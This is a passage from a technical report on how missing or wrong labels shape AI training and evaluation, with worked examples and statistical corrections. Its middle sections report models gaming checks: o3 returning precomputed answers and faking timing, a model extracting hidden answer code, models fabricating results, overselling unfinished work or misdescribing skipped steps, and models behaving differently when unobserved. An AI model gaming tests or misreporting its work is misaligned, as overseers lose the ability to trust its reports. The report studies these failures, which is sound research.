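| What the system might do | Checking rate needed, no penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
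| Skip the work, h = 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Skip the work, h = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Skip the work, h = 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Try, then hide a failure | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Large penalties do more harm, though, when reviewers mistakenly reject correct answers. Suppose reviewers check 10% of claims, wrongly reject a fifth of the correct answers they check, and deduct 9 points for each rejection instead of awarding 1. A correct answer then earns 0.8 points on average instead of 1. If reviewers catch only half of the false claims they check, every rate in the table doubles, and without a penalty, even checking every claim would not be enough for tasks with h = 0.3.

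In the running example, reviewers check easy tasks more than they need to and hard tasks too little. Easy tasks need a checking rate of 5% and get 90%. Hard tasks, with h = 0.5, need 50%, but reviewers label only 5% of the wrong answers. Suppose the team trains on these labels, counts unlabelled answers as passes, and treats false claims like any other wrong answer. A false claim then scores 0.1 on an easy task, where honest work scores 0.95, and 0.95 on a hard task, where honest work scores 0.5. Checking a random 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones would make honest work score higher than a false claim on both, and it would take 200 reviews instead of 740. But each hard review takes longer, and reviewers may have skipped those tasks because they couldn't judge them.

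These results depend on how training treats unchecked claims by default. If the developer drops them from training, false claims never earn a reward, so honest work does better at any checking rate above zero. If they count as failures, honest work still does better but rarely earns a reward. With h = 0.3 and c = 5%, only 1.5% of honest attempts would earn a point, and in about 89% of groups of eight, no attempt would earn one. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, the model would learn nothing from those groups.

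### How training changes which cases get labels

One simple training method keeps the attempts that earned a reward and trains the model to imitate them. Suppose that in the running example, 1% of the system's attempts at hard tasks are false claims. Of these, 95% earn a reward, compared with 50% of honest attempts, so each round of training multiplies the odds of a false claim by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

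| Rounds of training | False claims on hard tasks | True success rate | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| 10 | 86% | 7% | 89% |

The recorded success rate rises while the true rate falls sharply. On easy tasks, the same training cuts false claims from 1% to about 0.1% in one round, so a team that looked only at those tasks would conclude that training had made the system more honest. The calculation assumes that the system occasionally makes false claims before training, since training can't reinforce something that never happens.

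Training also changes the labelling probabilities. Before training, a hard task had a 10% chance of getting a label. Once nearly all the answers to hard tasks are false claims, the chance falls to about 5%. A team that still used the old figure would treat each labelled hard answer as standing for ten answers, when it stands for about twenty.

Training can also change why labels are missing. Suppose reviewers skip answers that look polished, and polish is at first unrelated to correctness. If polished wrong answers go unreviewed and are rewarded, training will produce more of them. Polish then becomes associated with wrong answers, and unless the team records how polished each answer is, labels that were missing at random are now missing not at random. More generally, a system that can distinguish the cases people check from those they don't may behave differently on the two.

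Penalties can contribute to the same process. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warns against punishing a model whenever an automatic monitor detects cheating. This discourages the cheating the monitor detects, but also rewards cheating it doesn't detect. METR cites experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) as evidence that strong training pressure can have this effect. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them, which removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to hide it.

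A loop can also run from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. This is good evidence that such loops happen, but weak evidence about the effect of missing labels, because the reward model scored every output and could have learned to favour goblins even if people had labelled everything.

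### Rewards that exist but are not always seen

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formal model for tasks with missing rewards. They usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which at each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard theory assumes the agent always sees the reward. A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a monitor, which shows the agent either the true reward or nothing.

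Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this setting with the better-known partially observable problems, in which the state of the world, rather than the reward, is hidden.

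Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem solvable if the agent can see every reward under some circumstances, which is much like the overlap condition for labels. If even one reward is never visible, no method can guarantee the best behaviour, because the agent can't learn whether the action that earns it is the best or the worst available. They therefore aim for the best worst-case result, treating every reward that can never be seen as the lowest possible. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it will never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. An agent following their approach takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

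Many learning algorithms do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. The bonus shrinks each time the agent sees the reward for an action. If the reward is never visible, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps returning to the one action it can't learn about. Counting unchecked claims as passes has a similar effect, since it gives the highest reward to work that nobody has checked.

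Pure caution also has a drawback, because an agent that assumes the worst about every reward it hasn't seen may never try actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between seeking out rewards it could observe and acting cautiously about those that remain unknown. They prove that their algorithm gets close to the best worst-case behaviour after a limited number of steps. It also learned faster than an earlier method on more than 48 test problems.

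In some of these problems, the agent has to give up points to see its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes one in which pressing a button turns on monitoring, and the agent loses points while it stays on. An agent that assumes the best about unseen rewards takes a small coin nearby instead of a larger one further away, because it has no evidence that the larger coin is worth more and taking the nearby one stops the loss sooner. It has to accept losing points for a while to learn which coin is better. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to pay for expert reviews.

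The framework covers only missing rewards, because it assumes that the monitor never shows a false one. It also defines success by the true rewards, including the hidden ones, whereas training a language model on recorded passes optimises it for the record, which may be wrong.

### Cheating when every attempt has a score

Most published examples of reward hacking involve wrong labels. METR's 2025 report describes tests in which AI models worked on programming and AI research tasks and a program scored the results. For one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly, and the attempt received a false label.

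METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR's leading explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the model was different. So the comparison can't show how much difficulty matters.

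The measured rates also come from selective checking. On RE-Bench, METR looked for unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it found cheating. On HCAST, scores can't exceed 1, so METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those by hand. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, each missed cheating that the other found. METR concludes that it may have substantially underestimated how often models cheat.

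After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so it had not misunderstood the task. Instructions barely helped. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to MIRI, the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, that difference could easily be chance, but the request didn't solve the problem.

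People can give wrong labels too. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a language model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators who had limited time, without making the model better at the tasks. The evaluators checked the answers but accepted too many wrong ones.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing the effect of missing labels in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage and fake good behaviour in other settings. The cheating arose from tests that passed bad work. But the team then added ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, and the model behaved well in chats while still misbehaving as an agent. The safety training included no labels for agentic work, so the misbehaviour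 persisted there. More varied safety training reduced it.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A label can be present and accurate but measure something other than what the developer wants. Automated tests mostly check whether code works, while the people who maintain the code also care whether they can read it and build on it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of those had passed all the tests, and METR estimated a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

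This study was small, and METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers judged the work. METR (2026) followed it in March with a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

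The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was still 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. They rejected some for poor style, but others because the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else. In those cases the tests gave wrong labels even as a measure of whether the code worked.

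METR's main calculation also uses a default outcome. Maintainers mostly saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on just one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the results. The error may be larger in other benchmarks. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding evaluations that tests taken from real pull requests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular solution.

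Neither METR study shows that tests caused the models to write code that maintainers would reject. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But if a developer trains a model only on whether its code passes tests, nothing in training rewards good documentation. Every patch has a test result but no label for the quality of its documentation. METR suggested in 2025 that models might improve faster on whatever a program can score.

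### What to record when a model cheats

When an evaluator catches a model cheating on a task, the false label becomes a missing one, because the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The evaluator then has to choose a default outcome.

METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

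| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Dropping the attempts left no data for several long tasks, so overlap failed where it mattered most for the measurement. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

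OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6 also acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, according to the trade publication R&D World. Fabricated results fit the account of unchecked claims better than tampering with a scoring program does, because they earn credit only if nobody repeats the work. But the admission doesn't show whether such claims went unchecked during training.

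METR took some comfort from how visible the misbehaviour was, since a company that detects and reports cheating would probably notice worse things too. It also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. A fall in detected cheating could mean the models cheat less or have become better at avoiding detection, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of detected cases alone. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

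### Overselling on work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the most direct argument that missing or unreliable checks cause bad behaviour. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he wrote that AI models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He found this worst on tasks that were large, difficult, unlike ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check.

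For example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described keeping the old code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

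He blames this mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. The parts that models skipped were usually the ones they were likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily test. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out such parts without mentioning it. This is the threshold argument applied to parts of a task for which both h and c are low. He also suspects that training discouraged long attempts. If effort lowers the score for honest work by k points, from h to h − k, the checking rate needed to make honest work worthwhile rises from 1 − h to 1 − h + k.

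Wrong labels, like missing ones, could produce this behaviour. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often believed misleading write-ups, and that cheating runs could look better to them despite achieving less. A fooled grader gives wrong labels, so checking more cases with it wouldn't help. Greenblatt got better results by telling reviewers exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that a combination of prompts and reviews tailored to each problem fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

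His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and what other users told him. He didn't measure how often models oversold equally difficult work that was easy to check. He points out that he uses AI in unusual ways, often leaving agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He acknowledges that he can't always tell whether a model is misrepresenting its work or isn't capable enough. He infers his account of the training from the models' behaviour.

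In a LessWrong reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted most of the description and said it had persuaded them that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but they disagreed about how much it matters. They said the models seem to follow crude habits that worked in training and usually admit to their failures when asked. A few years ago, many people expected models this capable to deceive their developers strategically and pursue harmful goals of their own, and the employee argued that it is good news that they don't. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less sure that no current model reasons about how to please its grader.

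A forum moderator made the argument more general. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart, and apparent success is usually easier to produce. This is the case where c = 0, and training favours false claims on any task that honest work might fail. However, the argument doesn't show that developers' graders are that poor. Models may also carry honest habits over from tasks with good graders, though how far they do so is an empirical question.

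Another commenter reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at finishing whole tasks. At least a month earlier, a company that builds training tasks for Anthropic had told the commenter about new rules meant to prevent some of the behaviour Greenblatt described. If the new rules caused the improvement, this would support his view that grading was to blame, but Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models. Greenblatt had given a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

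Difficulty and lack of checking went together in nearly all his examples, and the threshold formula predicts that either one increases false claims. A developer could separate their effects by training copies of one model on the same tasks, checking a different share of claims for each copy, and then grading all their work carefully. If missing labels are the cause, the copies checked less often should make more false claims on tasks of the same difficulty.

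## Reweighting labelled cases and modelling who gets labelled

A team that can't collect more labels can still try to correct for the missing ones. It can weight some labelled cases more heavily than others, so that together they resemble the full set. Or it can model how cases get labelled and fit that model alongside the one it wants. Either way, the team has to assume something about the labels it hasn't seen.

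### Inverse-probability weighting

If reviewers label one hard task in ten, each labelled hard task can stand for ten hard tasks. *Inverse-probability weighting* applies this idea to every case. The team first estimates the labelling probability π(x) for each kind of case, using its record of which cases have labels. It then gives each labelled case a weight of 1/π(x) and takes the weighted average:

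estimate = Σ Rᵢyᵢ / π(xᵢ) ÷ Σ Rᵢ / π(xᵢ)

Unlabelled cases have R = 0 and drop out of both sums, so the formula can be computed without their labels. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the method to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on surveys, where the formula divides by the number of cases instead of the sum of the weights.

In the running example, 720 of the 800 easy tasks have a label, so each gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Only 20 of the 200 hard tasks have one, so each gets a weight of 10. The 684 right answers to easy tasks then count as 760, and the 15 right answers to hard tasks count as 150. The estimated accuracy is therefore 910 out of 1,000, or 91.0%, which is closer to the true 86% than the raw 94.5% but still 5 points too high. The correction for verification bias works the same way, with a weight of 1 for patients who tested positive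 and 10 for those who tested negative.

Weighting gives the right answer, apart from chance, if labels are missing at random, but here they aren't. Weighting restores hard tasks to a fifth of the total, but it can't change the 75% accuracy among the labelled hard tasks. Weighting right answers on hard tasks by 1/0.15 and wrong ones by 1/0.05 would give exactly 86%. But the team can't estimate those two labelling probabilities, because it doesn't know how many of the unlabelled answers were right.

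### Small probabilities and zeros

Large weights make the estimate less precise. Changing one easy label from right to wrong lowers the weighted accuracy by about 0.1 points, while changing one hard label lowers it by a full point. For the hard tasks, the variance of the estimated accuracy is roughly p(1 − p) / (nπ), where n is the number of hard tasks, p is the accuracy among the labelled ones, and π is the probability that a hard task is labelled. Halving π therefore doubles the variance. In the running example, weighting raises the 95% margin of error from 1.6 points to about 4. If reviewers had labelled only 1% of the hard tasks, the margin would be about 12 points.

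These margins assume that the team's labelling probabilities are correct. Kang and Schafer tested what happens when they are wrong. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, in which half the outcomes were missing and the observed half averaged 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined which outcomes were missing, so the fitted labelling model was wrong, though it looked reasonable. With 200 cases, the weighted estimate had a root-mean-square error of 8.4. With 1,000 cases, the error rose to 12.1, larger than the 10-point error from not correcting at all.

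A few enormous weights caused most of this, and the median error with 1,000 cases was only 2.8. In *Comment*, a reply to the paper, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation and found one sample in which a case had an estimated labelling probability below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been 0 or 1, the Horvitz–Thompson formula could have given an average above 17. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the average between 0 and 1, but one case would nearly determine it in a sample like that. Analysts often cap extreme weights. Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the cases with such weights, because those cases are the most informative about the unlabelled ones.

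If a group of tasks has zero probability of being labelled, it has no labelled cases to weight. Suppose reviewers had skipped every hard task. The easy tasks would still count as 760 right answers out of 800, and the accuracy calculation would run without an error message. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 95%, which is the accuracy on easy tasks only. Dividing by all 1,000 tasks gives 76%, which counts every hard task as a failure.

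De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) combined weighting with the idea, described earlier, of using experts' agreement as the label. When workers at the child-abuse hotline had less than a 5% estimated chance of passing a case on for investigation, the team used their decision as the label. It weighted the remaining cases by 1/π(x). The team acknowledges that the weights would still be wrong if workers had acted on signs of danger that nobody recorded.

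### Doubly robust estimation

A team can also predict the missing labels from a model m(x) of how accuracy depends on recorded features. *Doubly robust* estimation combines this with weighting:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + Rᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / π(xᵢ) ]

The first term is m's prediction for every case, with or without a label. The second corrects those predictions using m's errors on the labelled cases, weighted using π. If m is right, the errors average out to zero whatever the weights are. If π is right, the weighted errors cancel m's mistakes on average. So the team needs only one of the two models to be right.

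The running example shows this, using a deliberately crude alternative for each model:

| Predicted accuracy | Labelling probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% easy, 75% hard | 90% easy, 10% hard | 91.0% |
| 90% for every task | 90% easy, 10% hard | 91.0% |
| 95% easy, 75% hard | 74% for every task | 91.0% |
| 90% for every task | 74% for every task | 94.5% |

The doubly robust estimate reaches 91.0% if either model is good, but it doesn't reach 86% even if both are. The accuracy model is fitted to labelled tasks and then applied to unlabelled ones, which is valid only if accuracy on tasks of the same difficulty is equal in both groups. The weights require the same condition. Kang and Schafer call this assumption, missingness at random, the foundation of doubly robust methods. Using two models gives two chances to get the answer that would be correct under that assumption.

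Two slightly wrong models can also do worse than one. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, with 1,000 cases and both models wrong, a standard doubly robust estimate, which uses both models, had a root-mean-square error of 157. Predicting the missing outcomes by ordinary regression alone had an error of 1.7. Robins and colleagues replied that the simulated population happened to suit regression. When they hid the observed half of the outcomes and revealed the missing half, regression did worse than every doubly robust method they tried. They also described doubly robust methods that can't produce impossible values. When the weights are very uneven, they recommend either trying several models and reporting how much the answer changes, or not estimating the average at all.

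Some doubly robust methods allow labels to be missing not at random. They also need the odds ratio, which measures how strongly labelling depends on the label itself and has to come from somewhere other than the labelled data. As *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) explains, the estimate will generally be biased if that ratio is wrong, even when the other models are right. For hard tasks in the running example, the odds of getting a label are 0.15/0.85 for a right answer and 0.05/0.95 for a wrong one, a ratio of 3.35. A team that knew this ratio could divide the 3-to-1 odds of a right answer among labelled hard tasks by it, find that 85 of the 180 unlabelled answers were right, and arrive at exactly 86%.

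### ImplicitRM

Weighting also needs real labels of both kinds, and feedback such as copying never confirms that a response is bad. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for this situation. They write the observed feedback as

Y = Y\* × T

where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the response and T is 1 if the user is disposed to react to it. The two hidden variables divide responses into four groups. If p is the probability that the user likes a response and q is the probability that T = 1, an uncopied response belongs to each group with these probabilities:

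| Group | Y\* | T | Y | Probability if uncopied | With p = 0.8, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1 − p)q / (1 − pq) | 6.25% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) | 75% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq) | 18.75% |

ImplicitRM estimates p and q with two small neural networks that read the same summary of the prompt and response, which comes from a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. Training repeats a short cycle:

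1. The networks estimate p and q for a batch of responses.
2. The algorithm calculates the four group probabilities and holds them fixed.
3. It trains the first network towards the total probability of the two positive groups.
4. It trains the second towards the total probability of the two active groups.

In the table's example, an uncopied response gets a preference target of 0.75, whereas the naive method would give it 0. After training, the first network serves as the reward model. The procedure is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between estimating hidden values with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

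Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback from three datasets with known ratings: helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split the ratings at the median into good and bad, hid much of this information from the training data, and tested the reward models on the full ratings. The table adds other methods to the comparison given earlier, with each score an R², the share of variation explained:

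| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no reaction counts as bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting helped little, and it made results worse on HelpSteer. It is designed for data in which a recorded 0 means a bad response, but most methods of this type had to treat the absence of feedback as a 0 here. Methods built for data with only positive labels did much better, and ImplicitRM beat the best of the others by 0.03 to 0.05.

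The team also removed parts of ImplicitRM to see which mattered. One version ruled out the "positive and passive" group, and the other stopped the q network from learning. One version scored 0.244 on HelpSteer and 0.685 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other scored 0.219 and 0.646. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which version got which scores, so it's unclear which part matters more.

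The first of these versions has no "positive and passive" group, so its preference target for every uncopied response is 0, which makes its training objective identical to the naive one. It should therefore have scored about 0.118 on HelpSteer, as the naive model did, but it scored at least 0.219. Something else must have differed between those runs, perhaps the tuning, and that difference could also explain part of ImplicitRM's lead.

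In a final experiment, the team used the reward models to train two language models for safety, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the results. With Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the naive reward model with ImplicitRM raised the share of safe responses from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. With Qwen3-4B, the shares on the same benchmarks rose from 91% to 98%, 92% to 99% and 81% to 90%. ImplicitRM's shares were two to four points above those of the best of the three other methods tested. However, the judge counted every refusal as safe, and the team did not test whether the models still answered harmless questions.

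*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), by several of the same researchers, addresses a related problem in which users sometimes give mistaken feedback and mostly react to responses they feel strongly about. The method adjusts the training objective for mistakes and weights each example by the inverse of the probability that a user reacts to it. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. The weights can correct for strong feelings only to the extent that the recorded features of a response predict those feelings.

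### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But ImplicitRM calculates those probabilities from p and q, and p is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

The data determine only the product of p and q. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of response, they may like 80% of those responses and copy a quarter of the ones they like, or like 25% and copy four-fifths. At the extremes, they may like all of them and copy a fifth, or like a fifth and copy every one they like, as the naive method assumes.

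ImplicitRM's training cycle can't choose between these explanations either. Suppose the current guesses satisfy pq = s, where s is the observed rate of feedback. Averaged over copied and uncopied responses, the next preference target is

pq × 1 + (1 − pq) × p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) = p

so the guess reproduces itself, whether it is 0.8, 0.25 or anything else above s. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, used nearly the same calculation and warned that this kind of objective is not an unbiased estimate of the true error. If the group probabilities come from the model's own predictions, a model that predicts that users like everything gets a perfect score. ImplicitRM avoids the most direct form of this by holding the group probabilities fixed during each update, but "users like everything" is still one of the solutions at which training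 can stop.

The two networks are also interchangeable. They have the same inputs and design, and their training objectives are the same with the roles swapped, so only their random starting values determine which one learns preference and which learns the tendency to react. If both start near 0.5 for every response, as untrained networks roughly do, and are flexible enough to fit every rate, both should end up near √s. In the earlier copying example, users liked 80% of both factual answers and conversational replies, but copied 48% of the factual answers and 1.6% of the conversational replies. ImplicitRM would then score them at about 0.69 and 0.13, which improves on the raw copy rates of 0.48 and 0.016 but still heavily favours factual answers.

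The simulation could not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues set the probability of T = 1 at 1 for good responses and 0.5 for bad ones, then adjusted the share of good responses with feedback by hiding some at random. Bad responses never produce recorded feedback, so the 0.5 has no effect on the data. Every good response was therefore equally likely to get feedback, whatever its topic. The simulation tests how well a method handles good responses that look bad, but not topics on which users seldom react. In this setting, √s ranks responses correctly and is often closer to the truth than s, which may be why ImplicitRM did well. Making T depend on Y\* also contradicts the proof, which assumes that the two are independent given the text of the prompt and response.

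### What could separate preference from feedback

Extra assumptions can make p and q *identified*, meaning that unlimited data would determine them. One option is to assume that the tendency to react depends on fewer features than preference does. Suppose the chance that a user copies a response they like depends only on whether the conversation is factual or casual. Then, within each type, a response copied twice as often as another is twice as likely to be liked. Comparing the two types requires a further assumption, for example that each includes some responses nearly everyone likes. If users copy 60% of the best factual answers and 2% of the best casual replies, then q is about 60% for factual conversations and 2% for casual ones. Bekker and colleagues make assumptions of this kind, and point out that they are realistic when whoever applies the labels can't see or interpret some of the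 features.

Search engines have the same problem, because users click on a result only if they notice it and find it relevant. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out exactly when click data can separate noticing from relevance, provided that the two depend on different variables. Suppose users click on a page 40% of the time when it appears first and 20% when it appears second. Then they must notice the second result half as often as the first. If they click on a different page 15% of the time when it appears second, they would therefore click on it 30% of the time if it appeared first.

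Such comparisons need pages that have appeared in more than one position. Chen and colleagues draw a dot for each position and join two dots if some page has appeared in both. Relevance is identified, up to a constant factor, if and only if every dot is connected to every other, directly or through other dots. If some are not, swapping a few pages between positions can connect them. A search engine could also assume that users notice two positions equally often, which requires no new data but may be wrong.

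A chatbot company could similarly measure how a copy button affects copying by showing the same response with a prominent button to some users and a hidden one to others. But it couldn't measure how the type of conversation affects copying by moving a casual reply into a factual conversation, because the type also affects which replies are good.

Assuming a shape for the two functions can also help separate them. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that if p and q are both logistic functions of a weighted sum of features, their product determines the two functions but not which is p and which is q. So even under this strong assumption, the data can't show whether users like 80% of responses and copy a quarter of those, or like a quarter and copy 80% of those. An analyst would need outside knowledge to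 decide, for instance that the function with very low values for casual chat is more likely to describe copying. The result also requires both functions to be exactly logistic, and ImplicitRM's networks don't have to be.

### When the records show who was tested

Unlike chatbot logs, medical records often show which patients were tested. A tested patient without the disease is a known negative, so an analyst no longer has to infer two unknown factors from their product alone. Chang and Wiens use this information in their own expectation-maximisation method for hospitals that record untested patients as healthy.

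The method starts with two models, one of illness, trained only on tested patients, and one of how likely doctors are to test each patient. It then repeats two steps. The first keeps the results of tested patients and fills in the illness model's predicted probability for everyone else. The second retrains the illness model on these values, with an added term that compares the recorded diagnosis with the predicted probability of illness multiplied by the probability of testing. For an untested patient, this term lowers the predicted risk, and lowers it more if doctors usually test such patients. If the probability of testing is zero, the term has no effect, and retraining adds no new information about that patient.

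In one setting that Chang and Wiens simulated, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test members of the healthier group. They repeated the simulation with many different relations between features and illness. Their method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for their method. They also used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood test for sepsis, and hid some of the results. Their method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results.

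The method is better suited to ranking patients than to estimating how many are ill. Its training objective gives double weight to tested patients who are ill, so even if doctors tested everyone, a group in which half the patients were ill would get a predicted risk of 67%. The method also assumes that testing depends only on recorded features, so it would not fix the running example, where the 75% accuracy on labelled hard tasks is itself misleading.

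### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman addressed labels that are missing not at random in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). A standard application is women's wages, which researchers see only for women who have jobs. His model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it:

y = β·x + ε, observed when γ·z + u > 0

Here x and z are recorded features, and ε and u stand for everything unrecorded. If ε and u are correlated, the outcome affects its own chance of being seen. Heckman assumed that the two follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve, which makes the bias calculable:

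E[y | x, z, R = 1] = β·x + ρσ λ(γ·z)

Here ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. An analyst estimates γ from the record of which cases have labels, calculates λ for each labelled case, and adds it as an extra variable in the regression for y.

Suppose experts grade answers to hard tasks on a numerical scale, with σ = 10 points and ρ = 0.5. If they label 90% of these answers, λ is 0.19 and the recorded grades are about 1 point too high on average. The grades are 4 points too high if they label 50%, and 8.8 points too high if they label 10%.

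To correct the grades, the team has to estimate ρσ, which is difficult when z contains the same features as x. Over much of its range, λ is close to a straight line, so its effect is hard to separate from that of β·x in the regression. Only the slight curve in λ distinguishes the two, and that curve comes from the assumed normal distribution. If the real distribution has a different shape, the correction may be badly wrong, and the error may be hard to detect from the labelled data.

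A more reliable approach uses an *excluded variable*, one that affects whether a case gets a label but has no connection with the outcome. Suppose reviewers label 10% of hard tasks in busy weeks and 50% in quiet ones, the tasks and answers are otherwise alike, and recorded grades average 4.8 points higher in busy weeks. Dividing this gap by the difference in λ, which is 0.96, gives ρσ = 5. The team can then subtract 4 points from the quiet-week average to get the true average. This estimate of the bias uses the observed difference between busy and quiet weeks, but the last step still relies on the bell curve, because reviewers left half the tasks unlabelled even in quiet weeks. Reviewer assignment can also serve as the excluded variable, if it has nothing to do with the task.

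## Comparing reviewers and bounding what stays unknown

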